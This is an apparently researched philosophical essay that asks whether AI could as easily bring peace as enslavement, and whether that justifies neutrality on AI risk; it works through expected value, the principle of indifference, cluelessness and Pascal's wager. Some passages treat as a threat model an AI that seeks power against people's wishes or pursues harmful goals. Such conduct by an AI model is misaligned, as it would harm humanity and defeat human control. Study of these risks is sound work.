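# Does the possibility of good AI outcomes justify a neutral stance on AI risk?

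## The argument and what "neutral" can mean

According to the symmetry argument, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could turn out very badly but could also turn out very well, and these possibilities offset each other, leaving no more reason to worry than to hope. In a common version, a machine clever enough to enslave humanity would also be clever enough to end war, so the sensible attitude is neutral.

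The bad outcome in that pairing is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting enslavement. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that the philosopher Toby Ord's definition includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and irreversible dystopias, but they themselves reserve "existential risk" for extinction because most public discussion is about extinction. The wider definition suits the symmetry argument better because it covers enslavement, which humanity would survive.

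In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but doesn't share the fear. He is more troubled by people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Hubinger's estimate is a credence of more than 0.1, where a credence is how probable a person thinks something is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Well-informed people hold very different credences about whether AI will cause human extinction.

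### The argument step by step

Popular objections to worrying about AI have had little careful academic treatment, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. They take three of them and rewrite each as numbered premises with a conclusion. The symmetry argument is not among their three, but it takes the same form easily:

1. Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as the lasting enslavement of humanity.
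2. Advanced AI could equally bring an enormous benefit, such as lasting peace.
3. So the two possibilities offset each other.
4. So the right stance on AI risk is neutral.

The argument depends on what "equally" means. It may mean only "also", as when someone looks at a grey sky and says it could equally stay dry. Premise 2 is then hard to deny, but step 3 does not follow, because two things can both be possible when one is a thousand times more likely than the other. If "equally" means "with the same probability", step 3 comes closer to following, but premise 2 becomes an empirical claim that needs evidence. Even then, the possibilities offset each other only if the benefit would be as large as the harm.

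The version of the argument that weighs enslavement against peace combines two ideas that are easier to find separately in print. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, describes the fear that superhuman machines might "enslave humanity as a sub-species" and pursue their own ends. The hope of peace goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that America and Russia might build the first two such machines, and guessed that the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join into one. He called this "a possible route to world government". But he thought peace depended partly on who was in charge, and that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under United Nations control, since otherwise the machines might come into conflict with one another.

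The closest match to the whole argument in the literature is "Let's Gamble", an entry in a catalogue of sceptical arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it as the view that possible intelligences include benevolent, neutral and malicious ones, and that perhaps only a small subset are malicious. On this view, humanity may get lucky and produce a harmless or helpful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) by chance. Someone who makes this argument thinks the odds are good and wants to go ahead, whereas a believer in the symmetry argument thinks the odds are even and professes to have no preference. "Let's Gamble" also counts only malicious machines as dangerous, which leaves out a machine that does terrible harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

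Yampolskiy answers in a single sentence that gambling with the future of civilisation "doesn't seem like a good proposition". This reply is thin, because people gamble sensibly when they start a business or consent to surgery. Whether a gamble is sensible depends on the odds and the stakes, and he discusses neither here. Elsewhere in the catalogue he lists, for later analysis, the objection that AI's risks are minuscule beside benefits such as immortality and free labour. Anyone who accepts that objection believes the benefits far outweigh the risks, and so has no need to argue that the two are balanced.

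Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, comes closer to the wording of the symmetry argument in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. In response to the fear that an AI will rewrite itself so that nobody can alter it, he suggests that it could "just as likely" decide to let anyone alter it. He supports this with little more than "Why not?" and concedes that "We don't know". Kelly doesn't end up neutral either, since he sees teaching ethics to machines as an opportunity to welcome.

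### Naming both outcomes without being neutral

Some of the best-known statements that AI could go either way come from people who were plainly not neutral about what to do. The earliest one here is from Good's lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He predicted that a machine good enough to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress, after which nobody would need to work. He thought that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good more or less accepted both premises of the symmetry argument, but he concluded that the outcome depended on something the machines' makers could influence, and that they should attend to it.

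He kept to this in his most famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. He was eager for one to be built, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. But he called it the last invention that people need ever make only on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also acknowledged that the human race might become redundant.

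Half a century later, in October 2016, the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge's transcript, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he hoped that AI would help to eradicate disease and poverty, and warned of autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and machines with a will in conflict with ours. He said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that "We do not yet know which." He then gave this ignorance as the reason he and others had called for more research in 2014. Someone who thought this ignorance made the good and bad possibilities cancel out would have had no reason to call for that research.

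The same pattern appears in the current debate. *AI's "No Fate" Future* (Siegler, 2026), a column written as staff at several AI companies were warning of human extinction, argues that no one knows what will happen. Siegler applies this both to the people issuing the warnings and to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who dismisses them. But he also says that stumbling into AI that improves itself might be bad or might be fine, and asks whether it is worth the risk. He reads the call for a pause by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as an admission that nobody knows where AI is heading. If this reading is right, uncertainty is a motive for Hassabis to slow down.

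### Expected value

Economists and philosophers typically evaluate choices of this kind by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Good remarked in 1965 that the "principle of rationality" had come to mean the advice to maximize expected utility, which is the same sum with outcomes measured by how much they matter to the person choosing.

Suppose a woman is buying a train ticket home from a meeting. A ticket for one particular train costs $40, but if the meeting overruns, she will miss that train and have to buy another ticket for $90. A flexible ticket, good for any train, costs $60. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the meeting will overrun, the expected cost of the cheap ticket is $40 + (0.3 × $90) = $67, so the flexible one is the better buy, even though the meeting will probably end on time. Now suppose she has no idea whether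 it will overrun and puts the chance at 50%. The expected cost of the cheap ticket rises to $40 + (0.5 × $90) = $85. She is now neutral about whether the meeting will overrun, but she has a stronger reason than before to buy the flexible ticket. She would be indifferent between the tickets only if she put the chance of an overrun at about 22%.

Good's 1965 paper has a sum like this about AI itself, and it is instructive because he left half of it out. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". By this he meant that the machine's value might be negative. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it, and he thought that a small enough chance of success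 would justify that outlay. Here he treated the value as positive. Put the uncertain sign back, suppose that a gain and a loss of one megakeynes are equally probable, and the expected value is

(0.5 × 1 megakeynes) − (0.5 × 1 megakeynes) = 0.

In arithmetic terms, the symmetry argument needs the good and bad outcomes to be equally likely and equal in size for the expected value to be zero. When the stakes are this large, even a small mismatch matters. If each outcome is one megakeynes in size and the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the expected value is 0.02 megakeynes, or twenty thousand Keyneses, positive or negative depending on which outcome is more likely. Someone who thinks the outcomes roughly balance has therefore not yet shown that the expected value is close to zero in absolute terms.

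### Neutral about what?

A person who claims to be neutral about AI risk may mean that she has no view on which outcome is more likely (neutrality about the odds), that she is indifferent about whether anyone builds advanced AI (neutrality about building), or that she is indifferent about whether to spend effort on reducing the risk (neutrality about effort). Much of the symmetry argument's appeal probably comes from confusing these. Neutrality about the odds sounds modest, and a listener who accepts it can seem to have also agreed that safety research is a waste of money.

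Neutrality about the odds is a state of belief in which a person gives the good and the bad outcome the same credence or, like Siegler, declines to give either a number. It leaves open whether to build advanced AI, because that also depends on how good the good outcome would be and how bad the bad one. If two people both put the odds at even, the one who thinks enslavement would be far worse than peace would be good should oppose building, and the one who thinks the reverse should favour it. A person who goes by expected value is neutral about building only if her credence in catastrophe equals the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building advanced AI and never building it have equal expected value. The economist Tyler Cowen starts from the claim that nobody can foresee where AI leads, and he favours going ahead.

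Neutrality about effort is even harder to justify, because effort can change the odds. At a credence of 0.22, the traveller does not care which ticket she buys, but she would still gain from a phone call that made the meeting more likely to finish on time, since she could then buy the cheap ticket with less risk. To be neutral about effort, she would also have to believe, for instance, that the call would make no difference or would cost more than it saved. Yampolskiy records similar beliefs about AI, including the objection that nobody can make AI safe, so safety work is wasted, and the complaint from some developers that safety work slows them down and makes their projects less competitive. Either might be correct, but each needs its own evidence, and the possibility that AI might bring peace is not evidence for either.

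Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they imagine a reader who has heard both hopeful and frightening stories and settles on a middling probability of catastrophe. They think this is a poor way to estimate the probability, but add that a reader who could get no further than fifty-fifty would already have "way more than sufficient" grounds for an aggressive international response. One can accept that conditional while rejecting their own estimate, which is far higher. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, go further and hold that even a very low chance of ending humanity justifies expensive precautions. That is harder to accept as it stands, because a precaution is worth its expense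 only if it lowers the chance enough, and a very low chance leaves little to reduce.

Being neutral about building AI is also difficult in practice. An individual can have no opinion, but a government that takes no position while companies keep developing AI is in effect letting them proceed. Someone who is indifferent may be content with that, but merely not knowing the odds is no particular reason to be.

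This report next covers the step from "possible" to "equally likely", then the evidence on which outcome is likelier. Whether the good and bad possibilities offset each other depends on how large a gain would make up for a catastrophe, and on the deaths and dangers that AI might prevent. The final step, to neutrality, must answer three objections: reducing a risk is valuable even when good and bad outcomes are evenly balanced, some harms can't be undone, and some moral rules put avoiding harm first.

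## Whether "both are possible" means "both are equally likely"

To get from "AI could enslave us or bring us peace" to "the chances are even", you need a way to assign probabilities when you don't know which outcome is more likely. The usual candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities you have no reason to rank. People use it all the time, and it often seems right. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of a stranger about to flip a coin. If you know nothing about the coin, not even whether it is fair, any credence in heads other than 0.5 seems arbitrary. She adds that medical researchers rely on a version of the principle when they analyse a trial starting from a "flat" prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours no answer over another.

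Greaves states the principle for any list of possibilities Q₁, …, Qₙ that exclude one another. If a person has no more evidence for one than for any other, and Q is the claim that one of them is true, then her credences C should satisfy

C(Qᵢ | Q) = C(Qⱼ | Q) for every i and j.

In words, supposing that one of the n possibilities will come about, each has probability 1/n.

### Why the answer depends on the list

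The value of n depends on who wrote the list, so people with the same evidence about AI can reach different expected values for building advanced AI. If the list is "good" and "bad", each gets 1/2, and the expected value is zero if the good outcome would be as good as the bad one would be bad. Another person might list peace, neglect (the machines leave people alone and change little), enslavement and extinction. Peace then gets 1/4 and the two catastrophes together get 1/2. If peace counts as +1, neglect as 0 and each catastrophe as −1, the expected value is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. An optimist could split peace into three outcomes: peace through a world government, through treaties that machines negotiate, or through machines that make weapons useless. On this list of six, peace gets 1/2, the catastrophes together get 1/3, and the expected value is about +0.17.

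Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. In Greaves's illustration, someone is about to take a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. The probability of red is 1/2 if "red" and "not red" are treated as equally likely, but 1/n if the n possible colours are. The value of n is also unclear, because nothing settles whether turquoise is a separate colour or a kind of blue.

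This would matter less if there were always one natural way to divide up the possibilities, but a well-known example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggests there isn't. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* (2018) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm long, and so with volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube will have sides shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with 1 cm sides has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so the probability is 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely. Length and volume are both natural ways to measure a cube.

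Many philosophers have concluded that the principle of indifference is false. Greaves thinks that goes too far, since nobody is willing to give up the coin case or ignore a doctor's statistics. She holds that some restricted version must be true, though she admits that nobody yet knows how to state it. The philosopher Roger White has suggested that the principle may be true and that people are too quick to declare two possibilities evenly supported.

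Neither defence gives the symmetry argument much support. "Good" and "bad" sort futures by how much people would like them, which has nothing to do with what would bring them about. A reader who knows nothing about her next book may love it or hate it, but that is no reason for her to expect to love half the books she reads.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

The best-known recent dispute about reasoning from ignorance to a stance on AI took place between two bloggers in March 2023. Tyler Cowen began it with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that most living Americans have spent their lives safe from war at home and from truly radical technological change, and that AI was about to end at least the second kind of safety. Nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would lead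 to. It helped bring about the scientific revolution, and it also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it, and he takes the same view of fire.

From this record he concluded that the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism". In his view, every specific scenario is unlikely, and extinction through AI is a distant possibility, like every other future people imagine. The fact that it can be put on a par with those futures "simply should not impress you very much". His advice was to "take the plunge".

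Cowen was agnostic only about the odds. He supported both building AI and working on safety, and had funded some safety work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He was not entirely agnostic even about the odds, since he expected the good from radical technological change to outweigh the bad considerably. It is hard to see how he could know this if no one can foresee even the medium-term results.

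Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea how this could go", which he named the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". He couldn't tell what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three possible versions.

On one reading, Cowen was appealing to a base rate, the frequency with which things of some kind have happened before. Very few things have ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence one should assume that AI won't. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The situation would be extremely uncertain and have no base rate, but it would be strange to feel reassured. One can also always invent a base rate. About a hundred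 major inventions since the start of farming have failed to wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, but by Alexander's count a more intelligent human species has arisen from an older one and displaced it about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. The evolutionary history is debatable, but his argument needs only the contrast. Deciding which comparison to use takes an argument about what AI is like, and Cowen had not given one.

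Another reading is that there are very many possible futures and human extinction is only one of them. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or on their way to settle Venus. If we count a hundred such stories equally and only one ends in everyone's death, the risk is 1%, and adding another hundred harmless stories would halve it. Alexander objects that the stories are not equally likely or even equally specific, which is the problem of multiple partitions again. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story about aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 years.

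Cowen's claim that all the possibilities are distant doesn't tell us whether existential catastrophe is likely. Existential catastrophe is a category of futures, and a category can be likely even when every future in it is unlikely. If there are a hundred possible futures, each with a probability of 1%, and forty of them end in extinction or enslavement, then the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The same reasoning applies to good futures.

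Alexander's last interpretation of the argument is that anything nobody can prove should be treated as impossible. He compares this to the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, when he says doctors took the lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

Alexander then offered his own rule, that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. For the statement that AI will cause human extinction, 50% would be alarming, and well above Alexander's own estimate of 33%. So under this rule, someone who claims complete ignorance about AI can't also be relaxed about it.

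However, Alexander's rule is the principle of indifference applied to a list of two, "true" and "false", so it has the same fault as the counting he had just rejected. For example, someone might be totally uncertain about each of three statements: AI will kill everyone, AI will enslave everyone, and AI will bring a free and lasting peace. The rule would give each a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, although at most one can be true. The rule is more useful as a challenge to Cowen. If his credence in extinction is well below a half, he must be relying on something other than ignorance, and he ought to say what. Alexander asked whether "distant" meant 33%, 5–10% or 1%, and pointed out that he had reached his own number by thinking about the matter.

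### Cowen's best case

Cowen called Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his central point, which was that all this was happening anyway. He said Alexander had also left out China, the possibility that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more of it, and the "negative bias" of long, closely reasoned treatments of the subject.

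The point about bias is the most interesting one for the symmetry argument. Cowen explained in his original post that destroying is easier than creating, so a person who tries to picture the future from scratch will struggle to see how a good one could work, whereas the story of destruction takes a single word, "boom!" The longer she thinks, the more pessimistic she becomes. This seems right about how people reason. Nobody in 1450 could have described a modern economy in enough detail to make it believable, and failing to describe a world that has adapted to AI today isn't strong evidence that no such world is coming.

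This bias is a reason to distrust a feeling of doom that comes from a failure to imagine anything else, but it doesn't show that the probability of doom is low. Short stories of salvation, such as "AI ends war", are also easy to tell, so one should also discount the prospect of peace in the symmetry argument. And Cowen's premise that it is easier to destroy than to create is a claim about the world as well as about storytelling. If there are more ways to wreck a society than to keep it going, a large change that nobody understands is more likely to do harm, other things being equal, which supports the pessimist's view.

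His other main point was that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. He argued that American dominance and slow technological change will end regardless of what anyone does about AI, so one should ask whether people will "at least get something" for their trouble. This is a better question than the one behind the symmetry argument, because it compares the results of building AI with the results of not building it. But Cowen's answer relies on his forecasts that waiting would lead to a Chinese version of the same problem, that no international agreement was available, and that the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises domestic chip-making, was unlikely to change China's medium-term path. Justin Weinberg, in *Thinking about Life with AI*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, remarked that comparing AI to fire and printing is itself "a bold prediction", and that uncertainty does not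 make speculation pointless. Cowen's forecasts about China and diplomacy, if correct, support going ahead even for someone who thinks the odds are poor, but agnosticism about the far future cannot replace them if they are wrong.

### Leaving room for what nobody has thought of

Cowen had also complained that Alexander took no account of "Knightian uncertainty". The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks, such as those of a dice game, from unmeasurable uncertainty. Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, defended talking in these terms in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). He uses the term to mean the possibility that our picture of the world has flaws or gaps that we can't account for directly.

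Ngo gives several reasons why a question about the far future may be the wrong one to ask. It may be ambiguous. Someone in 1923 who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years would not have known whether a future in which all humans were digital counted. It may rest on a mistake, like asking how heavy phlogiston is (the substance early chemists wrongly believed was released in burning). Or the answer may be something the questioner can't conceive of. Two hundred years ago, a person wondering whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science she knew without thinking of computer science. For such questions, Ngo recommends an answer of the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty".

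He thinks people often misunderstand each other when they argue about AI because some make this allowance and others don't. For example, one person says "my credence in catastrophe is 90%", meaning that she can see hardly any way for humanity to survive. Her listener assumes she has allowed for everything she might have missed, finds such confidence absurd, and stops listening. If she had said only that she could see very few ways for humanity to survive, he could have asked her why.

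Ngo's defence of Knightian uncertainty does not lead to neutrality. He says such uncertainty often makes little difference to what one should do, because it is hard to act on possibilities nobody can conceive of. In a comment Cowen published as *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo said he aimed in a technical paper to establish that AI might seek power against people's wishes as "a credible scientific hypothesis". He expected most people who found it credible to agree that investigating it should be a priority.

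A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that doubting your own model is reassuring only if the estimate you would fall back on is reassuring. This applies to Cowen too. Suppose a woman's model of AI gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks there is an even chance that the model is worthless. If she would otherwise put the risk at 2%, her overall credence is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.46. If she would otherwise put it at 50%, her overall credence is 0.7. Doubting the model lowers her credence from 0.9 in both cases, but how far depends on her fallback estimate, which she can't get from the doubt itself.

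### When unknown effects do cancel

There is a respectable philosophical argument that unknown good and bad effects offset each other. It began as a response to cluelessness, the worry that people may have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

The philosopher James Lenman raised this worry in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, summarized his argument as follows. Many acts affect which people come to exist, and those people have further effects, for as long as there are people. The consequences that anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. So if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting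 the Holocaust. But everyone knows that he did, so consequentialism is false.

Greaves shows how easily this happens. Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes where you both are for the rest of the day, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that night, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping. These effects almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing.

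Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that the good and bad effects don't simply even out over the centuries. If a man takes one-metre steps, each equally likely to be forward or back, his typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps he is on average about 80 metres away. Many of his steps have cancelled out, but a large remainder is left, and nobody can know in advance whether it will be forward or back. Greaves disagrees with Tyler Cowen, who relied on this kind of cancelling in a 2006 paper to answer the cluelessness worry for "big" actions.

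Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects cancel in expected value. Helping the woman might lead, by some long chain of events, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. Each such story has a precise counterpart that is just as plausible, so one should give them equal credence. Each pair then adds nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, and the decision depends only on what one can foresee. Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness. Lenman had considered this answer and rejected it because it relies on the principle of indifference, but the principle is at its most convincing here, since the two stories differ only in which act begins them.

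Others have defended the same result on different grounds. The MIT handout points out that if Lenman allows the principle, unknown reasons do not justify playing down known ones, since a human life is no less valuable when other lives are also at stake. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in a forum post, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, that high stakes nobody can see do not change ordinary judgements of expected value.

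Greaves contrasts these cases with "complex" cluelessness, where a person has some reason to think one act will tend to have better long-run effects, some reason to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. The nets save children's lives, and charity evaluators can estimate how many. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through its effect on birth rates, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. The two sets of arguments are not symmetrical, because they rest on different facts. No plausible rule requires a person to give a claim and its denial equal credence whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

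Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the division fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Perfectly simple cases are certainly hard to find in everyday life. Even someone choosing between two chairs might notice that one is nearer or looks slightly older. If Yim is right, cases where unknown effects cancel exactly are rarer than Greaves supposes, so it is even harder to claim that they cancel with AI.

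### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The symmetry argument also has an ancestor in the philosophy of religion. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that since reason can't settle whether God exists, people should bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the famous version as a sum. If God exists, betting on God brings infinite happiness, and everything else at stake is finite. For any probability p greater than zero, the expected value of betting on God is then

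(∞ × p) + (finite × (1 − p)) = ∞,

while the expected value of betting against God is finite.

Pascal first gave a simpler argument that assumed "an equal risk of gain and of loss", which, according to the encyclopedia, means a probability of one half. He apparently assumed this because "Reason can decide nothing here", so he too went from not knowing the odds to treating them as even. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the assumption "a monstrous premiss". The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a lottery ticket, which will either win or not win but has only a one in a million chance of winning. In a lottery, though, reason can decide something about the odds. Pascal could drop the assumption because his reward was infinite, so his argument works however small the probability. The symmetry argument still needs it, because its conclusion depends on the odds being even.

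The most common reply to Pascal, the many-gods objection, illustrates how one possibility might cancel another. Craig Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* attributes one of the earliest versions to Denis Diderot, who remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Later critics added a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. If such a god is possible, disbelief also has infinite expected value. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes exactly those who bet on him. For every god who gives a reason to believe, one can describe another who gives the same reason not to. The philosopher Neil Manson has made a similar objection to the precautionary principle.

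Duncan thinks this reply fails as people usually give it, because bare possibility isn't enough. He compares two free lottery tickets. In both lotteries someone draws a ball from an urn containing a million balls, one white and the rest black. The ticket he calls Safe Bet wins on black, and Long Shot wins on white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both have infinite expected value, but only a fool would take Long Shot. So Duncan replaces infinity with H, a finite number as large as anyone likes. He writes p_c for the probability of a god who favours Christians and p_s for that of a god who favours sceptics. Christian belief then has the higher expected value when

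p_c − p_s > f/H,

where f is a finite number that depends on what people gain or lose in this life. Since H is enormous, f/H is practically zero, and everything turns on which god is more probable. A mirror image offsets the original only if it is about equally likely, and inventing it does not make it so.

Duncan then asks which of the two gods is more likely. He thinks scripture gives very weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. But if a god has provided too little evidence, he finds it slightly less monstrous for that god to reward people for respecting the lack of evidence than for ignoring it. He sees no way to weigh these considerations precisely enough to say which god is more likely. He therefore concludes that Pascal's wager is indeterminate, not that the two gods are equally likely.

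### Are enslavement and peace mirror images?

In the mirror images in Greaves's example and the reply to Pascal, the same kind of outcome follows from the opposite choice. The last row of this table shows the equivalent for AI.

| Choice | A possible story | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a woman across the road | Helping leads to a future dictator | Not helping leads to a future dictator |
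| Believing in God | A god rewards those who believe | A god rewards those who don't |
| Building advanced AI | Building it leads to enslavement by machines | Not building it leads to enslavement by machines |

The symmetry argument pairs the possibility that building AI leads to enslavement with the possibility that it leads to peace. These are different outcomes of the same choice, and nothing in Greaves's reasoning implies that they are equally likely. The true mirror image would be enslavement by machines as a result of not building AI, which is very hard to believe, since machines that nobody builds can't enslave anyone. When judging expected value, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable whenever one has clear reason to think it more likely on one choice than on another, even if it is very unlikely on both. By that standard, enslavement by machines is a foreseeable effect of building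 them and has to be included in the calculation.

A defender of the argument might reply that if one country holds back, another will build the machines and enslave everybody with them, which is close to Cowen's point about China. But this reply depends on particular claims about what rival governments want and can do, which might be true or false. No opposing set of claims is the same except for which act comes first. The same is true of peace. AI might help prevent a war, or a race to build it might start one, and these two possibilities depend on different facts.

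Even if enslavement and peace aren't exact mirror images, they might still have equal support. The argument's best evidence for this is that a machine clever enough for one is clever enough for the other. That may be true, but it concerns only what the machine could do. What it would do depends on its aims, on who controls it and on how people respond, and these considerations are of very different kinds. Some people argue that most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for humanity, while others point out that its makers are trying to give it good ones. Someone who can't weigh these against each other faces complex cluelessness, like the donor wondering about bednets and population, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

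### Unranked is different from equal

One alternative to believing that the odds are even in such a case is to hold imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. More exactly, a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions, all of which her evidence allows. She might say, for example, that her credence in catastrophe runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and that nothing she knows favours any point in between.

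Give peace a value of +100, catastrophe −100 and never building AI zero, and suppose for simplicity that building it must lead to one or the other. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building AI is

100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p.

At p = 0.3 this is +40, and at p = 0.7 it is −40, so building is better than not building under some of the probability functions in her set and worse under others.

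Greaves compares three rules for acting on such a set. The most liberal allows an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function, so our imaginary person may either build or refrain. A stricter rule allows an act only if no alternative does better on any function, so she may not build and may not refrain. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether she may build and indeterminate whether she may refrain. Greaves tentatively prefers this rule because it best explains why such choices are so uncomfortable. Most people choosing between two equally good options would simply pick one and feel no unease.

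One way to tell whether two options are equal or merely unranked is to improve one of them slightly. If the credence in catastrophe is exactly 0.5, building AI has an expected value of zero and ties with not building it. Add a benefit worth 1, such as a cure for a minor illness, and building is now better. If the credence instead runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected values run from −40 to +40 without the improvement and from −39 to +41 with it. Building still has a positive expected value on some credences and a negative one on others, so she still can't rank the options. Anyone who uses the symmetry argument to say the outcomes offset each other must therefore accept that any small bonus should settle the matter in favour of building. Few people who feel unsure about AI would accept that, which suggests that they don't think the odds are even.

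On the orthodox view, a rational person has a precise credence, even if other people would settle on a different number. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an argument for this view. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow runs from 0.3 to 0.7. One bet costs you $10 if it rains and pays you $15 if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Each has a positive expected value at one end of your range and a negative one at the other, so the liberal rule lets you turn down both. But taking both would earn you $5 whether or not it rains. Someone with a precise credence who went by expected value would never turn down both.

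Anthony DiGiovanni defends imprecise credences in *Should you go with your best guess?*. He distinguishes credences from betting odds. A credence is the weight a person gives a possibility because of how plausible she finds it, while the odds she would accept reflect a further decision about what to do. Theorems such as the statistician Leonard Savage's show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected value with precise probabilities. DiGiovanni replies that those probabilities need not be what she believes. He also argues that even if a being with unlimited powers of reasoning ought to have precise credences, this doesn't tell people with limited powers what theirs should be. This seems a fair answer to anyone who thinks precise beliefs can be inferred from behaviour. It less clearly answers Elga, who objects that the person with the range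 gives up a guaranteed gain.

DiGiovanni has also written about unawareness, the problem that people have not conceived of many of the outcomes that matter. Ngo's questioner, who had never heard of computer science, was in this position. She could set aside some credence for "a science I haven't thought of", but she could hardly say how good or bad that science would be. With AI, the probability of "something nobody has imagined" might be large, and those futures might be mostly good or mostly bad, so treating them as neutral is also a guess.

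In 2025 researchers proposed a rule called bracketing for people in this predicament. Roughly, they should set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose by the ones they can judge. Someone who felt clueless about both enslavement and peace would then decide about AI by its nearer effects, perhaps on medicine and jobs. Bracketing gives some guidance where the liberal rule gives none, and it doesn't assume that the bracketed effects add up to zero. But it requires people to ignore what may be the largest consequences of their choice, and it is not obvious why being hard to judge should make those consequences count for nothing. As with the cubes and the books, a person can also reach a different answer by dividing the possibilities differently, without learning anything new. If they bracket everything AI does after 2050, the nearer effects decide. If they bracket only what superintelligence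 does, a war that countries fight over AI in 2060 still counts and could change the answer.

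## Evidence about which outcome is more likely

Anyone who makes the symmetry argument needs evidence about AI itself, because not knowing whether AI will bring enslavement or peace is no reason to think the two equally likely. Many of the people most worried about AI think the evidence points towards catastrophe. They believe that a superintelligence would be disastrous by default, and that a good outcome would take skills nobody has yet.

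### Why catastrophe might be the default

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Intelligence here means skill at getting results. A machine could in principle use that skill to cure diseases or to cover the planet in solar panels, and being good at planning does not make either project more attractive to it.

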